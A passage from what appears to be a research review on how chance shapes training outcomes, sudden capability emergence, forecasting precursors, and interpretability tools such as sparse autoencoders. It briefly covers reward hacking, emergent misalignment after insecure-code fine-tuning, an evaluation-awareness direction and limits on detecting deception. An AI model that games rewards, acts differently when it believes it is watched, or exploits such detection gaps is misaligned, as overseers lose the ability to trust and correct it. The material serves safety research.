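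Both kinds of network score almost perfectly on examples like those in training. To tell which rule a network had learned, a developer would have to know where the rules disagree and test it on those cases. The same could happen with a model's aims, although aims are very different from grammar rules.

### When a skill appears during training

Zhao and colleagues compared finished networks, while Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when a skill appears during each run. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained nine additional models at each size and saved each one at 154 points during training.

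In one test, a model reads a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and has to supply that token. Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as having this skill once the correct token was its most likely output. Some of the smaller models never learned the skill, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

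The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then increased sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Since most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, this could be a steep rise over many steps rather than a sudden jump.

To find the cause, the researchers looked at attention patterns. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights it assigns, for each token, to the earlier tokens, which determine where it takes information from. The researchers computed the patterns in the first checkpoint with the skill and transplanted them, one head at a time, into the checkpoint just before it. They then transplanted the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once. This recovered most of the missing performance, even though they changed nothing else in the earlier model.

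The transplanted patterns often made sense. In the copying test, one head attended to the previous token and another to the place in the first string to copy from. The method also worked for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. However, it brought each skill forward by only one checkpoint. The rest of what the model needed for each skill was evidently in place at that earlier checkpoint, but the experiment does not show that it was there much before then.

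These results give some support to the quantization model's assumption that skills are discrete. But Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single examples, and found that different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. A model's average score on many examples could therefore rise more gradually than its score on any one of them. In the models with 410 million weights, two copying examples relied partly on the same heads. Their 16 most important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

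### A task that isolates the cause

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network has to discover which three bits determine each new bit, and this choice stays fixed throughout training. The mapping is called linear because each new bit is the remainder when the sum of its three input bits is divided by two.

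The total loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops, and each drop corresponded to learning one of the output bits. In one case the researchers examined closely, two heads shifted at the same moment from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the relevant inputs. Networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

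The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. So the arithmetic was easy, and nearly all of the delay came from finding which inputs to attend to.

The number of possible patterns probably explains much of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. Networks learned patterns that used a single bit or every bit, and patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest. With 32 input bits, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps except the patterns that used one bit or all of them.

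Adding attention heads made learning more successful, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern in a given time, the chance that at least one would find it would be 34% with eight heads and 81% with 32. Real heads are not independent, but the calculation shows how the chance of an abrupt discovery could rise smoothly with network size. The architecture also matters. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on another synthetic task.

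### What both sides of the emergence dispute missed

Berti and colleagues describe the explanation based on chance as a third position in the dispute over emergence. The claim that jumps come only from the choice of metric is wrong, because the clusters persist when researchers measure loss. Averaging over more test questions would not remove the clusters either, since the variation is between networks.

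Because training outcomes depend partly on chance, the claim that an ability switches on at a certain size also needs correcting. A developer who sees a leap at 10 billion weights may have found only the first size at which their own run happened to succeed. Smaller models trained with other seeds might already have the ability, and a larger one might still lack it. A real minimum size can exist, but plotting one run per size is a poor way to find it.

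The threshold and gradual views can both be right, but about different quantities. An individual network can acquire a skill within a short stretch of training, as the threshold view expects, while the chance of acquiring it can rise gradually with network size, as the gradual view expects. But only someone who has trained enough copies to see that gradual rise can use it as a warning.

### What one clean test shows

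A safety test of a finished model is still evidence about that model, however much luck went into its training. The trouble starts when developers apply the result to another run, such as a retrained version or a larger successor. If a recipe produces a dangerous ability with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 40%, a single run will lack the ability 60% of the time. In the earlier example with six sizes, a developer who trained one model at each of the three smallest sizes would have a 46% chance of not seeing the ability at all, even though most runs at the next size have it.

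If an ability does not appear in any of ten training runs, the true probability of it appearing in a run could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs without the ability, and a test that never misses it when it is present. The same reasoning applies to safety training, because a method that removes a bad behaviour in one run may fail in the next.

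### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Average scores usually vary little between pretraining runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' scores was below one percentage point on every benchmark except two small ones. But all ten models still scored at chance on the standard version of MMLU when training stopped after 210 billion tokens. A separate 13-billion-parameter model's score on that version jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. The repeated runs therefore ended too early to show whether the timing of the jump depends on the starting weights.

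Training runs with similar average scores can also give different answers. Only two of the 50 Pythia runs were outliers, but van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

Results after pretraining are more mixed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), repeated reinforcement learning runs on models with 32 billion weights gave coding scores within about half a point of each other. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run moved scores on a 1,000-question test by roughly twice the test's 3.4-point margin of error.

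In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, to write insecure code and tested whether they also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Two models did so with both of the random seeds tested, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other. This evidence is limited because two seeds are too few to show whether results cluster, and an effect that misses significance may still be present.

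The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* by Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026). They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to admit when an attempt failed. In 20 separate runs, they trained it on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. After training, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% across the runs, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In eight runs with a 32-billion-weight model, the share admitted ranged from 6% to 63% on a conservative count, although the puzzle scores also varied more.

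These differences can arise late in training. Feng and colleagues saved one run halfway through and continued it ten times with different random choices in the model's attempts. In the most extreme of eight such experiments, final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters only the rounding, also made runs diverge.

Reinforcement learning is probably sensitive to rounding because the model learns from text it generates itself. For a fixed random draw, the chosen word is a step function of the word probabilities, so a tiny change in them can change which word is chosen, and every later word and update may then differ. Sampling can therefore introduce a true discontinuity, even though each update to the weights is small.

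A behaviour seems to vary less between runs when training specifies it more firmly. When Feng and colleagues taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when, the frequency of the phrase after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts also halved the variation in admissions, but the model solved fewer puzzles. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

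### The cost of repeating a run

The clearest evidence for two clusters comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and from narrow skills such as counting, copying and answering in a set format. Nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs for a frontier model, so it is unknown whether results for skills such as planning a cyberattack or deceiving an overseer also form two clusters.

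The main obstacle to repeating training runs is the compute they require. The longest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 hours on GPUs, the chips usually used for training. Twenty such runs would take two million GPU-hours, about five times as much as the whole study. The paper also reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Repeating both stages ten times would therefore take nearly 28 million GPU-hours. Even safety research on smaller models often relies on one trained model, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mostly does, because testing a model again takes much less compute than retraining it.

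Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute than repeating all of it, but may miss most of the variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models with 1 billion weights had nearly the same weaknesses when only the seed of their safety training differed (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar ones when the pretraining seed differed too (0.81).

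## Sudden change within one training run, and whether it can be forecast

A developer who cannot afford to repeat a training run can still save the model often and measure what changes inside it. In several small networks, researchers have found gradual internal change well before an ability appeared. Whether they could have used this change as a warning depends on what they knew before the run began.

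### Memorising first, generalising much later

The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers that had to fill in gaps in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers return to zero after a fixed count, like hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 and 6 are neighbours.

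In their most extreme example, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The rise therefore took up to 900,000 steps, and it looks much more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis than on a linear one.

The delay depends heavily on the data and the training method. On another task, with networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other settings. On some operations the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced grokking on images, language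 and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so the delay is not a fixed property of the task.

### What happens during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

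The finished network adds two numbers, a and b, by rotating around a circle:

1. For a frequency k, it represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle for a is 2πka/113.
2. It combines the two angles with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This amounts to rotating by the first angle and then by the second.
3. For every possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c and computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This has its maximum value, 1, when c is correct.
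4. It adds up the results for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this description by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

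They then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually inside a network before its behaviour changes suddenly. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Memorising the pairs hardly requires the frequencies, but the algorithm depends on them, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

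During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the algorithm. Restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose during this period, but ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, which required larger weights than the algorithm did, and the test loss dropped suddenly.

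So the network changed gradually inside for about 8,000 passes before the jump. But nobody could have used these two measures as a warning during that run, because both depend on the five frequencies that the finished network used, and an observer halfway through would not have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also say that, even with these measures, they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

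A measure that didn't require knowing the algorithm would be more useful. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes one based on how strongly the updates to different weights are connected. The measure rose gradually and crossed a baseline as the networks learned, but the networks were tiny, and the experiment used only four examples and no separate test set.

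It is also unclear how much grokking reveals about language models. Grokking experiments repeat a small data set thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, although both still dropped sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results hold for large-scale pretraining.

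### Two heads that need each other

Language models do have a well-documented sudden change of their own. It involves in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of it to two kinds of attention head that work together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the mechanism works as follows:

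1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore holds a record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. An induction head in a later layer looks for an earlier position with a record that matches the current token, "Mrs". It finds the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token it found, which makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation.

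The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also mislead the model. When induction heads formed, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1–2% of the way through for large models. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so models typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

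Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. One-layer transformers normally develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the preceding token, one-layer models developed both, and deeper models developed them earlier than usual. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, because it is mostly correlational and some runs had only about 15 saved checkpoints.

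The change is abrupt partly because each head is of little use without the other. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training starts from weak, accidental versions of both. Improving one makes improving the other more useful, so progress accelerates, as in the two-weight network described earlier.

In simple settings, theory can predict how the training time before a sudden change varies. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a minimal in-context learning task and finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length should therefore roughly quadruple that time.

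The relation between a model's internal changes and its outward behaviour varies. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually acquired induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. Internal measures can also change abruptly. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked two such measures in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. Both jumped between consecutive saved versions, from training steps 256 and 512, so someone with only those versions would have seen no gradual rise.

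### Breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss curve

Induction heads affect so many predictions that they leave a bump in the average loss, but most skills affect too few predictions to do this. Nanda and colleagues give a small example from a network that learned to add five-digit numbers. Each of the six digits in the answer had its own sharp drop in loss, but one drop was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another.

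Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method to find such events without naming the skills in advance. They follow the loss on each token separately and split every change in it among different directions in which the weights can move. For one token and one direction, approximately

change in loss = (slope of that token's loss in the direction) × (distance the weights moved in it)

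with a correction for curvature. They add up these changes over training and group tokens whose curves have a similar shape. Tokens in the same group probably depend on the same skill.

The method was tested on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. After the split by direction, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry.

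In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Some groups improved suddenly in one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough indicates a concept the model either knows or does not know, with little in between. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the average hides differences in timing. They report that 36% of the groups in the addition task had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off. But they define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 36% figure is evidence of when the groups changed but not of how sharply they changed.

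The method also requires frequent measurements, every 20 steps in the addition experiment, which Kangaslahti and colleagues warn may be too expensive for larger models. Because the method uses directions collected over the whole run, in its present form it explains a run after it has finished.

### Stages of training

Researchers can also detect change without knowing its mechanism by tracking the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a network's current solution is. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The coefficient alternately changed and levelled off, and they used the plateaus to divide the run into five stages. They then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

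| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | None identified |

Some of the preparation for in-context learning happened even earlier than the table shows. During the second stage, the heads that would later work together began to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

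These results support the idea that the coefficient responds to important changes, and repeated runs gave similar stages. But the coefficient fell while the previous-token heads formed, whereas the standard account from singular learning theory describes switches to more complex solutions, which would make the coefficient rise. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem.

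They also studied a small transformer that estimates linear relationships from examples in its prompt. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, and the coefficient fell sharply.

The coefficient shows that something has changed, but not what. Hoogland and colleagues could interpret the third and fourth stages because earlier research had described induction heads. A later study, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), used the same stages and still left the last one unexplained. Researchers have since applied the coefficient to models with up to 9 billion weights, but according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), they had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict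 a transition before it happened.

### Howe's forecasts

Finding a precursor in a completed run is much easier than issuing a warning in time. A warning system can miss the event, warn too late, or warn when no event is coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested for all three failures using induction, an ability whose precursor was already known.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition made the correct token about seven times as probable in two consecutive tests. The alarm sounded when a measure of previous-token attention in the first layer reached a fixed level.

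The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the time to emergence. The runs triggered the alarm in nearly the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change that was already under way. The early, slight improvement in copying did not predict the timing.

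Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the interval contained the actual emergence time in each of the other 15. This improves on ignoring the alarm, because emergence times across all 30 runs spanned 1,750 steps.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them triggered the alarm.

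Howe then publicly committed to the rule before testing it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Together, these 19 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

Halving the learning rate, or the amount of text per step, more than doubled the number of steps between alarm and ability, so the fixed interval did not apply to all training settings. But across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to emergence. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a prediction that the ability would emerge at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 10,000, that means between steps 11,100 and 13,600. This rule succeeded in all five runs of another blind test,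 but nobody knows why the fraction is about 84% or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

### When the alarm is wrong

The alarm worked in the first language partly because previous-token attention was useful there only for copying repeated passages. Howe next built a language in which the token before the current one also helps to predict the next token, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not a network could learn induction. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop.

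Howe addressed this by requiring a second signal at the same moment, a slight improvement in copying. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction could develop, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before induction emerged, and the order of the alarms across runs exactly matched the order of emergence. The copying signal alone also gave brief false alarms in two of those ten runs, so neither signal was reliable by itself.

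More forecasts failed in Howe's work on grokking. One forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning on networks that learned to classify images, but most of that warning disappeared when Howe altered the training method. The forecaster had kept false alarms low by relying on features such as the size of the weights, which no longer tracked generalisation under the new method. Another measure, which needed no labelled examples, seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. In a confirmation test it gave false alarms on runs that never generalised, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

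Publicly available models provide a limited check at larger scale. In the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, previous-token heads formed before the copying ability. The OLMo-2 model, for example, had these heads after 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy. However, all five Pythia models that Howe examined acquired the ability at the same checkpoint, so they cannot show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. The smallest Pythia model also partly lost its induction heads late in training, so an ability that appears as forecast may not last.

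### What frontier developers lack

These results support the gradual view in one respect, since an ability that appears suddenly can have a precursor that is visible earlier. But Howe's alarm worked because researchers had spent years finding out how induction heads operate. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for skilled deception or for planning a cyberattack. The dangerous ability may also be one that nobody expects, and developers would then have no precursor to watch and no test to show when it has arrived.

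Even a known precursor could mislead developers the way Howe's second language did. Skilled deception probably requires a model to keep track of what other people know and believe. That ability is also useful for teaching, fiction and ordinary conversation, so a warning based on it would flag many harmless models. Developers would need additional signals, and to choose them they would need to know how the component abilities combine into deception.

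To measure false alarms, developers would need models that cannot acquire the ability. Howe could train many of these on a single graphics card, whereas a frontier developer usually has one full-scale run. Howe suggests removing the training signal that an ability depends on, or using an architecture that prevents the ability from forming. For deception, though, it is hard to know which text to remove. Any change to the training method might also alter the timing, so developers would have to check the alarm again.

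The warning might also be short. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and Howe's 84% applies, although nobody has shown that it holds for any other ability. An ability that appears on day 60 would come with more than nine days' notice. One that appears on day 2, as induction heads might, would come with less than eight hours' notice.

Nanda and colleagues suggest working out mechanisms in small models, then looking for parts of those mechanisms in larger models. Researchers came to track induction heads this way, but the method only helps with abilities that small models have in some form.

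Another approach is to forecast bad behaviour from general statistics of a training run. Barez and colleagues describe work by Abahana and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly in training while its answers get worse. They forecast it from signs such as how far the model has drifted from its starting point and how varied its outputs are. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the method would rank the first as riskier about 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to help developers decide which saved versions to examine more closely, but not to clear a model as safe.

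## What interpretability finds inside trained networks

Developers can also search a network after training for whatever produces a dangerous behaviour. How well this can work depends on the network's structure. If the network consists of discrete, symbol-like parts, researchers could in principle list them all. But if its structure is continuous, any list is an approximation, and researchers have to decide where one item ends and the next begins.

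### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token the model reads. In the smallest version of GPT-2, this vector contains 768 numbers. Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most now study combinations of neurons.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If h is the activation vector and φ is an arrow of length 1 in the concept's direction, the strength of the concept is

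φ · h = φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + φ₃h₃ + …

Adding a multiple of φ to h should make the model act as if the concept were more strongly present. Researchers use the word "feature" for whatever represents a concept inside a network, whether or not it is a direction. The hypothesis is partly discrete and partly continuous, because the directions form a list, like a vocabulary, but the strength of each direction can take any value.

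A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. If 20 other concepts are active at strength 1, their overlaps disturb the reading of a given concept by about √20 × 0.036, or 0.16. If 768 others are active, the disturbance is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

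Barez and colleagues consider the linear hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, and they consider superposition unproven in large language models. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts even when the network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by a stored direction and adds up the results, which should reproduce the original vector. The stored directions form the SAE's dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

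(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

where λ is a constant and every stored direction has length 1. The second term rewards short descriptions.

Suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 1.2A + 1.6B and 2C reproduce the vector exactly. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first description and 2 in the second, so the SAE should activate only C. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages on which C is most active and name the feature.

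### Circuits, switches and automata

The best evidence for discrete parts comes from changing a feature and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, and suppressed it to see how the model would behave without that awareness. These experiments show that a direction affects behaviour, but not that the model represents a concept such as refusal in that direction alone.

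A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Induction heads and the algorithm for modular addition are two examples. Both resemble short programs that a person can write down. The addition network carries out its program by rotating around circles, which is a continuous operation, so a network can follow discrete steps without containing discrete symbols.

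Even a careful account of a circuit may be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found gaps in both. These networks were small and had exact tasks, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the programs learned by language models to behave more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

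The search for symbols inside networks is older than language models. Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, and Barez and colleagues count both among the forerunners of circuit research. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of internal numbers at each step. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton with two states can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by switching states at each 1 and staying in the same state at each 0.

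To extract an automaton from a network, researchers divide the space of its internal vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and record in a table how each input symbol moves the network between states. If the table predicts the network's outputs on new strings, the network works like a discrete machine even though its internal numbers vary continuously. However, the method suits tasks that have an exact solution with a few states, and most of what a language model does has no such solution.

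### Entries that split and absorb one another

Entries in an SAE's dictionary often split as the dictionary grows. For example, an entry for mathematics may be replaced by separate ones for algebra and geometry. If the network contained a fixed list of symbols, a larger SAE should find more of the list and leave the earlier entries unchanged. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes splitting as fairly harmless, because people can still recognise the pieces, but identifies a worse problem, which it calls absorption.

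Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). Since "short" also starts with S, its activation vector is (1, 1). A dictionary with the two true directions needs both entries at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second entry is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that entry alone reproduces the vector at strength 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

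Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a more general feature, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

They then examined SAEs for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One entry detected words that start with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but missed "short". A separate entry for "short" carried information about its first letter, and switching that entry off strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, switching the entry off no longer had a significant effect.

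Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and adjusting the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, identified first letters better than any of the SAEs did. The information was therefore present in the model, but the SAEs had divided it up badly. An entry named "deception" could similarly miss some kinds of deception without anyone knowing which.

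### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The entries an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both closely matched those of the same entry in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Two SAEs with 32,000 entries each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of entries appeared in only one.

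One of the unshared entries responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, so the unshared entries were not all noise. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. One would expect larger dictionaries to increase the overlap if SAEs were converging on a single true list.

Some results are more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, although it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs for SAEs that use the standard penalty than for those that allow a fixed number of active entries.

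In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each entry was to reappear with a new seed. The average was about 75%. Most entries reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The smaller model, smaller dictionary and looser rule for matching entries probably explain much of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures.

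Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and they were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries lay in much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Two maps of a town can describe the same plane with different axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. Similarly, different SAEs may represent the same real, multidimensional structure with different axes. Researchers who want reproducible results may therefore have to report regions instead of individual features.

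### Circles and spokes

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE entries with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reproduced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

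Circular features may help explain why SAE dictionaries split features as they grow and why they vary between training seeds. An SAE has to cover a circle with many separate directions. With seven evenly spaced directions, every point on the circle is within 26 degrees of one of them, and with 70, every point is within 2.6 degrees. A larger dictionary therefore divides the circle into shorter arcs without finding any new concept. Different seeds can also divide the circle at different points.

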